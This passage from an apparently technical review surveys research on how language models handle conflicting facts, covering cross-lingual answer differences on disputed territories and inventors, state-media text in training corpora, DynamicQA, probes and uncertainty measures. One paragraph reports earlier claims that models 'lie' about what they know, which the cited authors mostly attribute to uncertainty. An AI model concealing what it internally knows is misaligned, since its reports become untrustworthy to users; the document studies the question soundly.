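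GPT-4's answers on Crimea suggest that it had learned both claims. It chose Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian, but its Russian answer also mentioned the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When Li and colleagues told it to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper", it chose Ukraine in both languages. Across territories with a single controller, this phrase reduced the gap between languages from 21.6% to 10.2% of the rate in rivals' languages, while beginning with "As a citizen of" the claimant country increased it to 33.8%. But the peacekeeper phrase created a difference over the Golan Heights, which GPT-4 normally assigned to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. With the phrase, it chose Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic.

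Newer models show similar shifts on contested history. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. They recorded how often each claimant's name appeared in the answers.

| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in the other languages |
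|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

An answer can mention Popov without crediting him with the invention. Only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers presented one inventor as settled fact and left out the rivals, so the language mostly affected whom the models mentioned. This is a weaker effect than a model asserting Lyon in one language and Geneva in another.

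Guey and colleagues suspect that text in each national language is responsible, but they could not measure the training data. As a rough substitute, they used the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. After adjusting for article length, the odds that a model named a claimant were still 1.50 times as high in the language associated with that claimant, down from 1.59. The models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading a language from the effect of writing in it.

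In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) extended such tests to 112 languages. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. It favoured Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70.5) than in Russian (−45.0).

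In 35 countries with survey data, the balance for each country's languages also had a correlation of 0.57 with favourable views of Russia. Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging in many languages may have entered the training data, though he did not trace any. The balance closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Weak language skills could account for some of the pattern, because a model that handles Sango poorly may give less decided ratings, which would also move the balance towards zero.

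*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 of 17 models were inconsistent between Chinese and English in their stances on Taiwan. But the test has only ten prompts, and its scoring is biased toward one side of the dispute.

### Differences in the texts themselves

Researchers need evidence about the training texts to attribute such answers to conflicts between them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for passages that overlap heavily with news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government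 or news sites, so filtering by website would miss most of them.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics, and random Chinese web pages, had a similar but weaker effect. This is direct evidence that text in one language can change a model's answers in that language. But Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, and a more favourable answer need not contradict a less favourable one on any fact.

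Wikipedia would be a natural place to look for factual contradictions between languages, since separate groups of editors write and update its more than 300 language editions. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for aligning tables across editions and classifying their inconsistencies. There appears to be no estimate for pairs of editions comparable to the 3.3% of facts within English Wikipedia. Editions also omit facts, which can cause retrieval failures but doesn't create contradictions. *WikiGap* (2025) describes earlier research showing that the English edition lacks facts found in others.

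In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an English Wikipedia article and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, then asked the same question in English and in the other language. The questions concerned facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. When the English article did not mention the fact, five commercial models, including GPT-5.5, found it in the other article almost equally well whichever language the question was in. When the English article had been altered to contain a false version, all eight models tested tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English.

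The test used text in the prompt, so it doesn't show what happens to contradictions in memory. It does show that a model with equal access to both claims can still select between them based on language.

### Scoring consistency between languages

The simplest score is the percentage of questions that receive the same answer in two languages, which is the paraphrase consistency of the previous section with translations instead of paraphrases. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced a more detailed score called RankC. It ranks the same M candidate answers by probability in each language and compares the rankings:

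RankC = Σⱼ wⱼ · P@j, where wⱼ = e^(M−j) / Σₖ e^(M−k)

P@j is the fraction of the top j candidates that the two languages share, and the weights wⱼ make agreement near the top of the list count more. With three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If French ranks Lyon, Geneva, Turin and German ranks Geneva, Lyon, Turin, the first candidates differ but the top two are the same pair, so the score is 0.335. If both languages rank Lyon first but order the other two cities differently, the score is 0.878.

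RankC, like paraphrase consistency, doesn't depend on which answer is right. Because it compares rankings, it also ignores the size of the probabilities. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compares answer frequencies instead. For each fact, the method draws ten answers per language at each of two temperatures, converts them to English and calculates the distance between the languages' answer distributions. The paper reports that answers from Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick were systematically unstable across languages.

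Qi and colleagues found that the models of 2023 had low consistency across languages, and that larger models were not visibly better. Languages that shared more vocabulary were more consistent with each other, and shared vocabulary mattered more than how closely related the languages were. But neither RankC, their measure of consistency, nor a comparison of frequencies can distinguish a retrieval failure from a disagreement between sources.

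Goldman and colleagues isolated retrieval failures by choosing facts that probably appeared in documents in only one language. They selected articles that exist in just one of 12 Wikipedia editions, wrote 384 questions from them and translated each question into the other 11 languages. The overall score is the percentage of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the article's language and the language being tested. The transfer score counts only facts the model knows in the article's language.

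| Model | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Size alone had a limited effect on transfer. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times that size scored only about 7 points higher. Larger models had higher overall scores mostly because they recalled more facts in the original language.

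Facts transferred more easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts well between German and Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, while its transfer score from Portuguese to Japanese was only 23.5%. These scores may overstate transfer, because a language with no Wikipedia article on a subject may still have other text about it, and the model could have learned some facts separately in both languages.

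Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Telling it to use knowledge from other languages raised its transfer score only from 62.3% to 64.4%. Naming the language raised the score to 70.0%, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 75.8%. The model had therefore stored some of the facts it failed to state without hints. When the prompt included the original passage, still in its own language, the score was 96.0%, so translating or understanding the text was rarely the problem.

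### Shared meaning and separate words

Research on how multilingual models work internally offers a partial explanation. According to *Paths Not Taken* (2025), early layers process the question in its own language, middle layers retrieve the fact in a form close to English, and late layers translate the answer into the question's language. A model asked in Thai for the main religion of Thailand would therefore reach something like the English word "Buddhism" before producing the Thai word.

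Recall can fail during that last conversion. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) gives examples in which the correct English answer ranks highest in the middle-to-upper layers, but a wrong answer in the target language overtakes it later. It proposes skipping the layers where this happens by estimating the final state from an intermediate one with a linear formula. *PolyFact* (2026) found the same failure in a base model and reduced it through reinforcement learning that promotes consistent answers. After this training, the target-language answer rose in earlier layers and overtook the English one.

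In these examples, the model retrieves the right answer but fails afterward. If a model never retrieves Maubert's birthplace when asked in German, improving the final translation would not help. The hints to Gemini suggest that such retrieval failures are also common, since an article's title identifies the subject but doesn't supply a translation of the answer.

When sources contradict each other, a model also has to select which answer to give. Ki and colleagues looked for attention heads that favoured the article in the question's language and disabled the eight with the strongest effect. This reduced the gap between languages by only 4.8 points on average across three 8-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning reduced the gap in Llama 3.1 much more, from 63.0 points to 1.5. But the training rewarded an answer that Ki and colleagues had specified in advance, so it teaches a model to give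 one answer in both languages rather than to tell users that the sources disagree.

### How much comes from conflicting texts

No study appears to have measured how much of the inconsistency between languages comes from conflicting texts and how much from failed retrieval. *ECLeKTic* shows that retrieval failures alone can be very common. Gemini 2.0 Pro failed to transfer 35% of the facts it knew to other languages, and these facts were so obscure that texts in those languages are unlikely to have made many competing claims about them. For ordinary facts, then, failed retrieval probably explains most of the inconsistency.

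Contradictory text is a more plausible cause when the subject is disputed, but it may not be the only one. Models may mention Popov less often in Danish because Danish text credits Marconi, or because Danish text rarely discusses Popov and the models don't retrieve what they learned about him in Russian. The 37-point difference for Popov therefore doesn't measure how much the training texts disagree. Neither does GPT-4's 13.7-point gap on disputed territories, which could also include a general preference for certain country names.

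Controlled training shows how weakly languages can share facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages. They added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how many documents about each fact appeared in each language. They then estimated the value of a document in language B for answering a question in language A:

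accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents in each language, and 100 × β_B/β_A is the value of a B document as a percentage of an A document's. In models with 360 million parameters, this percentage, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. It reached 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 1,000 documents in the other language are worth about 59 in the language of the question. Since a well-known fact can appear in thousands of documents, this may help explain why large commercial models still transfer many facts between languages.

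To remove every natural difference between the languages, the researchers next trained a model on two copies of English that had the same words and grammar but separate sets of tokens. The value was −2.6%, effectively zero. When they made half of the numbers representing each token the same in both copies, the value rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens are thus enough to keep facts learned in one copy from carrying over to the other, which fits the findings on vocabulary and script. Names such as "Irène Maubert" look the same in French and German but not in Arabic. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents raised the value for the real languages to as much as 12.6%, so other obstacles remain.

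In these experiments, the documents about a fact agreed in both languages. No published experiment appears to have used documents that give different answers in each language, but the same method could do so. Suppose 1,000 English documents give an invented person's birthplace as Lyon and 100 Arabic ones give it as Geneva. If an English document counts 0.9% as much as an Arabic one when the question is in Arabic, the 1,000 English documents count as only nine Arabic ones, and the model should strongly favor Geneva. If the model instead pooled all the documents regardless of language, it should favor Lyon by ten to one in both languages.

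A second group of invented people could have the same birthplace in both languages, and a third could appear in only one. Any inconsistency in these two groups would come from failed retrieval or translation, and the additional inconsistency among people with conflicting birthplaces would come from the conflict. Gaber and colleagues could also repeat the test with their two copies of English, varying how much of each token's representation the copies share. If the answers still depended on which copy the question used when the copies shared almost everything, the model would be using language as a clue to the source, because it could no longer be failing to retrieve the other claim.

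## Whether answer probabilities reflect disagreement in the corpus

To find out whether a model records a disagreement, researchers have to compare the share of documents that support an answer with the probability the model gives it. Under frequency matching, the two should be equal for each fact, so Lyon's probability should rise steadily as its share of the documents about Irène Maubert rises from 50% to 99%. Under collapse onto the majority, Lyon should get nearly all the probability once its share passes half, so a 60/40 split should produce much the same probabilities as a 95/5 one. A model that stores answers by setting should be confident under any one wording of the question but give different cities under different wordings.

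Averaging a model's answer probabilities over different wordings of a question can hide that its answer depends on the wording. Suppose seven of ten wordings give Lyon a probability of 0.99 and the other three give Geneva 0.99. Lyon's average probability is 0.696, and the averaged distribution has an entropy of 0.89 bits. A model that gives Lyon 0.7 and Geneva 0.3 under every wording has almost the same entropy, 0.88 bits. The two models look different only if we calculate the entropy separately for each wording, which gives 0.08 bits for the model that switches between cities and 0.88 bits for the other.

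### Entropy over meanings

Ordinary entropy treats "Lyon" and "Lyon, France" as different answers. Semantic entropy first groups the strings that have the same meaning and adds up their probabilities:

p(g) = Σ p(s), over the strings s in group g

SE = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.45, "Lyon, France" 0.15, "Geneva" 0.25 and "Genève" 0.15. The entropy over the four strings is 1.84 bits. Grouping the strings by city gives Lyon 0.6 and Geneva 0.4, and the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. The difference comes entirely from spelling and phrasing.

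### What DynamicQA measured

Marjanović and colleagues used semantic entropy to test whether facts with several versions leave competing answers in a model's memory. They expected the model's answers about temporal and disputable facts to have higher entropy than its answers about static facts, and to be harder to change with a passage in the prompt.

Each question in the DynamicQA dataset has two passages. For static and temporal facts, one is a Wikipedia extract containing the recorded answer, and the other is a copy in which a similar name replaces that answer. For disputable facts, the passages contain the two versions that Wikipedia editors disagreed over. The dataset has 11,378 question-passage pairs. The researchers tested three assistant models with about 7 billion parameters each. They drew ten answers to every question with and without a passage, and used another language model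 to group the answers by meaning.

Their second measure, the coherent persuasion score, is the size of the change that a passage causes in the model's answers:

CP = (1/RU) Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ ‖ pᵤ)

There are R groups of answers without the passage and U groups with it. Each p is the average of the model's token probabilities over the answers in a group, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers also counted how often a model switched to the passage's answer and how often it repeated its original answer when the passage contradicted it.

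| Model | Facts | Semantic entropy without a passage | Persuasion score | Adopted the passage's answer | Repeated its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Static | 17.7 | 6.9 | 78.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 | Temporal | 17.4 | 6.6 | 61.0% | 9.4% |
| Llama 2 | Disputable | 19.0 | 5.6 | 63.8% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | Static | 11.5 | 5.9 | 70.5% | 5.4% |
| Mistral | Temporal | 11.7 | 5.6 | 51.6% | 7.0% |
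| Mistral | Disputable | 12.4 | 4.1 | 62.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2 | Static | 10.4 | 4.2 | 61.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2 | Temporal | 11.1 | 4.0 | 44.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2 | Disputable | 10.4 | 3.4 | 59.5% | 7.4% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models show more intra-memory conflict on changing and disputable facts than on static ones, but the entropies support this in only four of the six comparisons. In Llama 2, changing facts have slightly lower entropy than static ones, and in Qwen2, disputable and static facts have almost the same entropy.

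Without a passage, the models correctly answered at most 13.1% of the static questions and 10.4% of the temporal ones, even though an answer only had to share enough words with the recorded one to count as correct. Many of the spread-out answers were therefore probably guesses about facts the models had never learned.

The entropy scores are hard to interpret for another reason. Ten equally likely answers have an entropy of only 2.3 nats, far below any figure in the table. The published formula is an approximation that averages the negative logarithm of each group's probability over the V groups:

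SE ≈ −(1/V) Σ log p(gᵥ)

These are the probabilities of whole strings, so a model that answers in long sentences scores higher than one that answers in a word or two. The formula also weights every group equally. If both answers appear among the samples, a 0.9/0.1 split scores 1.20 nats and an even split scores 0.69, although the even split is more uncertain. Differences of half a point between types of fact could come from the form of the answers rather than from conflict.

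The evidence on resistance to correction is more consistent. In all three models, passages changed answers about temporal and disputable facts less often than answers about static facts. Among Llama 2's answers to temporal questions, the persuasion score fell as the number of edits rose (correlation −0.27) and was more weakly correlated with the subject's popularity (0.10). The number of edits was also the strongest predictor in a regression that included popularity and entropy, but the regression explained only 14% of the variation.

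But a model that resists the passage is not necessarily repeating a remembered answer. Llama 2 gave the passage's answer for 84.8% of static instances and 66.2% of temporal ones, counting those where it already agreed with the passage. It repeated its original answer only 3.2 percentage points more often on temporal instances, so most of the 18.6-point drop came from answers that matched neither the passage nor its first response. The other two models show the same pattern. One explanation is that the models picked the wrong name out of the passage, since a footballer's article probably mentions several clubs.

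Llama 2's semantic entropy was also unrelated to its persuasion score on individual questions, with a correlation of 0.003. The model was no easier or harder to persuade when its answers were scattered than when it consistently gave the same one. The persuasion score measures how far a passage moved the answers, regardless of where they ended up, so a high score doesn't mean the model adopted the passage's answer. In every model, temporal facts have higher persuasion scores than disputable facts but lower adoption rates.

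The researchers also calculated the models' loss on the passage's answer when the prompt contained only the question. The loss was higher for temporal and disputable facts, which they interpret as meaning that these facts take more effort to update. At least for disputable facts, this result fits poorly with the idea of stored conflict, because a model that had learned both versions from its training documents should assign a fairly high probability to either one.

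### Counting documents in open corpora

DynamicQA relies on editing histories because the researchers could not search the models' training data. Some newer models have public training corpora, so researchers can count documents directly, but they have usually counted only the documents that support the correct answer.

These counts predict well whether a model recalls a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in OLMo, one of these models, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. For each question, *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the documents containing a verified answer in FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages. Nanochat, a small model trained on that collection, was more than twice as accurate on questions with the most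 frequent answers as on those with the rarest.

Neither result tests frequency matching, which depends on an answer's share of the documents. If 1,000 documents correctly say that a person was born in Lyon, the count for the correct answer is the same whether no documents say Geneva or 800 do, but Lyon's share is smaller in the second case. When all the documents agree, Lyon's share is 100% whether there are ten of them or 1,000. If the model recalls the birthplace better with 1,000, it does so because it learned the fact more thoroughly.

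*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) measures how closely a model's output probabilities follow the statistics of short word sequences in its training data, and finds that factual question answering depends more on this kind of memorization than other tasks do. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It predicts each token from the longest preceding text that also occurs in the corpus, then calculates the rank correlation between these predictions and the model's.

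A rank correlation compares only the order of the numbers. If answers to three different questions have corpus shares of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the model gives them probabilities of 97%, 98% and 99%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model has nearly collapsed onto a single answer for each question. Izzo's comparison of the Pythia models with their corpus avoids this problem by measuring the distance between the two distributions, but few of its contexts are factual questions with rival answers.

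In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced facts from OLMo 2's training data to the model's internal states, probabilities and answers. They counted how often the name of each person, place or concept appears in the data, then wrote multiple-choice questions about frequent names, names that occur exactly once and, for comparison, events after the training data ends. The models answered 70% to 83% of the questions on seen material correctly without examples in the prompt, and fewer than half of those on later events.

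The researchers sampled several answers to each question and recorded the share that matched the most common one. This share was 83% to 95% for material the models had seen in training and 71% to 80% for later events, which no training document describes. A model can therefore strongly favor one answer even when no majority in the corpus supports it. The exact rates may not apply to other questions, because these were assistant models choosing from a list, and the researchers had kept only later events that the models consistently got wrong when asked open-ended questions.

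A model can also give a name more probability than the relevant documents support because the name is common elsewhere. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could match medical and biological terms with their identification codes. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they tended to give codes and terms that are common on the web, but GPT-4 did not.

The reverse approach is to estimate corpus counts from inside a model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) did this using features of how a model links a subject to its answer. Its predictions were fairly good for how often an answer appears in the corpus overall, but barely beat the baseline for how often the answer appears together with a particular subject. A model's internal state may therefore be a better guide to how common the word "Geneva" is than to how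 many documents mention both Geneva and Maubert. The method could have missed information that the model stores in another form.

Only *Diagnosing our datasets* comes close to counting both sides of a dispute. It covers just 12 medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. Its questions were either neutral ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") or took the claim for granted ("How does X cause Y?"). The researchers classified the models' answers as supporting or denying each claim, so the correlation between the documents and the answers does not show whether a claim supported by 30% of the documents received 30% of the probability.

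### Human votes as a substitute for documents

Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, made the item-by-item comparison that the corpus studies lack, but with human judgments in place of documents. Their main test set contains pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people who judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from the other. The researchers compared the division of labels with the model's probabilities using half the sum of the absolute differences:

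distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If people split 70/30 on an item, a model whose probabilities match that split has a distance of zero, and one that puts all its probability on the majority answer has a distance of 0.30. On a sample of 300 items, the average distance was 0.24 for the best setting of Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, and 0.35 for a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The match was worse on the items that divided people most.

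We would expect that pattern from collapse, since putting all the probability on one answer produces the largest error when opinion is evenly divided. But a model that misunderstood the harder items would also do badly on them. The labels also may not reflect the training text, and the models had already learned to follow instructions.

The measurement method also affected the result. With the same type of prompt, the distance for Stable Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter assistant, was 0.38 when the researchers read the probabilities directly and 0.57 when they estimated them from samples. A study of corpus shares could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the method.

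### What probes can add

A model's internal state might contain a disagreement that does not appear in its answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with the output of linear probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Test | GPT-2 XL, answers | GPT-2 XL, probe | GPT-J, answers | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
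| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True or false statements | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in every case, and much better calibrated. Of the answers that a well-calibrated probe gives a 70% probability, about 70% are correct. The models were often overconfident when the probe was unsure. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare, except on the true-or-false statements, where the probes also made many errors.

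Earlier researchers described such mismatches as a model "lying" about what it knew. Liu and colleagues argue that most of them reflect uncertainty, or different strengths on different questions. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gave better results than the probe alone in four of the six cases. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, its accuracy was higher than the probe's by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the statements, but 1.7 points lower on the general questions.

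A calibrated probe trained to predict correctness estimates the probability that an answer is right, which can differ from the answer's share of the documents. Suppose the majority answer is right for 95% of the facts on which documents split 70/30. The probe should then give the majority answer 0.95, while a model that matched document frequencies should give it 0.70.

Most probes also handle contested claims poorly because their only categories are "true" and "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such probes must choose one even when the model's knowledge supports neither. It argues for a third category, which would include both contested claims and statements about things absent from the training data. This would stop a probe from reporting false certainty, but it wouldn't distinguish Maubert's disputed birthplace from the birthplace of someone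 the model had never encountered.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe fitted only to cases where a model complies with its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. Testing the probe on more cases of the same kind doesn't reveal this problem, so the paper concludes that researchers need test cases in which the possible targets disagree.

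In an ordinary set of facts, the true answer is usually the most common one, so a probe that detects popularity would appear to detect truth. To tell the two apart, researchers would need facts that most documents get wrong. No published probe study appears to have used contested claims where the share of documents supporting each answer is known. The closest evidence is an experiment by Joshi and colleagues, whose probes recovered both a true and a false answer from a small model trained on invented authors.

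Ye and colleagues report that probes separated rare facts with 84% accuracy, although the models expressed only 54% of them correctly, and that the gap was smaller in larger models. This suggests that a rare claim can be detectable inside a model even when the model doesn't express it. But chance performance may differ between the probe and the multiple-choice questions, so some of the 30-point gap could come from the tests. The facts were also rare but undisputed.

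### Asking about each claim separately

When a user asks a model where Maubert was born, the probabilities of "Lyon" and "Geneva" can add up to at most 1. If the user instead asks "Was Maubert born in Lyon?" and "Was Maubert born in Geneva?" in separate conversations, the model could give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for Lyon and 0.8 for Geneva. Checking claims one at a time might therefore reveal a minority answer that the model almost never gives when asked for the birthplace.

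Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared these two abilities, which they call generation and verification. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They then trained models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. All the models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, verification declined more slowly than generation.

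Next, they replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and trained the models again. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to verify each answer, the models could accept both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. They point out that nothing in the new text indicated that the old answer was wrong.

This is good evidence that a model can retain a claim that it no longer gives in open answers. It fits the capitals experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, in which yes-or-no questions recovered facts that the models had almost stopped stating. But in both studies, the models learned the rival claims one after the other. With a mixed corpus, the model would see documents for both Lyon and Geneva throughout training, and it might retain the minority claim better or worse.

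Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real data. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the correct score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and an incorrect one 12% of the time. The paper infers from these rates that if two people disagreed about a score, the model would accept both answers 10% of the time. Multiplying 80% by 12% gives this figure, but only if the two judgments are independent, so it can't show whether the model remembers two scores for some games. The incorrect scores were also made by altering the real ones, so few documents are likely to support them.

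In a closer parallel, Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were more likely to wrongly accept a song that had held the position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. Training documents link both the correct song and the one from the nearby week to that position, but on different dates, so the error may reflect confusion about dates more than disagreement in the corpus.

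Accepting both claims is also weak evidence that a model learned both if it tends to agree with any plausible suggestion. With more reasoning, the OpenAI models became more likely to accept statements, whether correct or incorrect. A test on Maubert would therefore need a third city, such as Turin, that no document gives as her birthplace. If the model accepted Lyon and Geneva but rejected Turin, it would probably have learned both claims, but the result would not show what share of the documents supported each. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to judge a statement false if it had a higher estimated frequency, but the researchers elicited those estimates rather than counting documents.

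### The experiment that is missing

Izzo's results favour frequency matching, at least for text that a large model has seen many times, and those of Pham and colleagues lean the same way. When each rival claim had one biography, their model favoured one answer by an average of 27 points. Exact matching would give a gap of zero, and complete collapse onto one answer would give a gap of nearly 100. But the average could also be 27 if about a quarter of the facts had collapsed completely and the rest were evenly split.

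The human-vote comparison tentatively supports collapse. The updating experiment shows collapse in the model's output, but the older claim survives in verification. Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented authors supports answers that depend on the setting. DynamicQA doesn't clearly support any of the three predictions, because its entropies don't separate conflict from ignorance and its edit counts don't measure document shares.

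No published study appears to have trained a model on facts with graded shares, from 50/50 to 99/1, and compared the probabilities with the shares for each fact. The graded mixtures in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* are the nearest equivalent, but the preference scores for those mixtures record only which solution ranked first. A researcher could summarize the missing comparison with one equation:

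ln[q/(1 − q)] = a + b ln[p/(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of documents that give Lyon as the answer, q is the probability the model assigns to Lyon, and Geneva is the only other answer. The constant a measures any preference for Lyon that the documents do not explain, and b measures how strongly the model responds to the shares. When a = 0, b = 1 is frequency matching, and larger values of b approach collapse, where the more common answer gets all the probability.

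| Documents for Lyon | Probability if b = 1 | If b = 2 | If b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Shares between 60% and 90% separate the predictions best. An even split would show whether the model picks a city arbitrarily for each person, because the value of a would then differ widely between people. At a 99/1 split, Geneva's probability is the useful number, and it could be 1% or 0.01%.

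The score would have to be computed for each fact separately, because an average across facts can hide a model's collapse onto a single answer for each one. Suppose the documents about each of 100 people split 70/30 between two cities. A model that gave all the probability to the majority city for 70 people and to the minority city for the other 30 would match the documents on average, but its probability for each city would differ from that city's share of the documents by an average of 0.42 per person.

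Invented biographies would suit this experiment. Each city would need to appear equally often overall, a condition that Pham and colleagues checked for the names in their two collections. The documents should be in random order, with both claims in the same mixture of styles, and the test should use several wordings of the question. A second version could put most of the Lyon claims in news articles and most of the Geneva claims in reference works, to see whether the model learns a separate answer for each type of document. Every person would need at least 100 documents for a 99/1 split. Repeating the test with 1,000 documents per person would help distinguish a minority claim that was too rare to learn from one that the majority had suppressed.

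## Telling disagreement among sources from the model's own ignorance

Suppose a model gives Lyon a probability of 0.7 and Geneva 0.3, however a user words the question about Irène Maubert. The model may have learned that its training documents split 70 to 30 between the two cities. Or the documents may all name one city, and the model has learned too little to be sure which. Semantic entropy is 0.88 bits in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, but the model should mention both cities in the first case and answer "I don't know" in the second.

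### Two names that fit imperfectly

Researchers usually call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process that produces the data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data would let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%.

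Maubert was born in one city, and a parish register could settle which. Only the choice of document is random. A document picked at random from the 100 will name Lyon 70% of the time, and a model that has learned this share can't predict any better which city the document will name. The disagreement is therefore aleatoric when a model predicts what a document will say, but epistemic when it judges where Maubert was born. Models are trained on the first task, but most users are asking about the second.

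Published definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differ. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats inconsistent labels as aleatoric. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) counts only the spread among valid answers as aleatoric. If the Geneva documents are wrong, this second definition makes all 0.88 bits epistemic, even in a model that has learned the documents' shares perfectly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) applies the terms to wrong answers, calling an error epistemic if the model states it confidently and aleatoric if the model hedges. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) treats the two-way division as too crude for language models. "Source disagreement" and "ignorance" are plainer terms for the two cases here.

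### Predicting a second answer

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, distinguish disagreement among sources from the model's own ignorance by training a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. Suppose 70% of sources give Maubert's birthplace as Lyon and 30% give it as Geneva. Two independent sources will both name Lyon 49% of the time and both name Geneva 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. Knowing the first answer doesn't help predict the second, which has a 70% chance of being Lyon whichever city the first source names.

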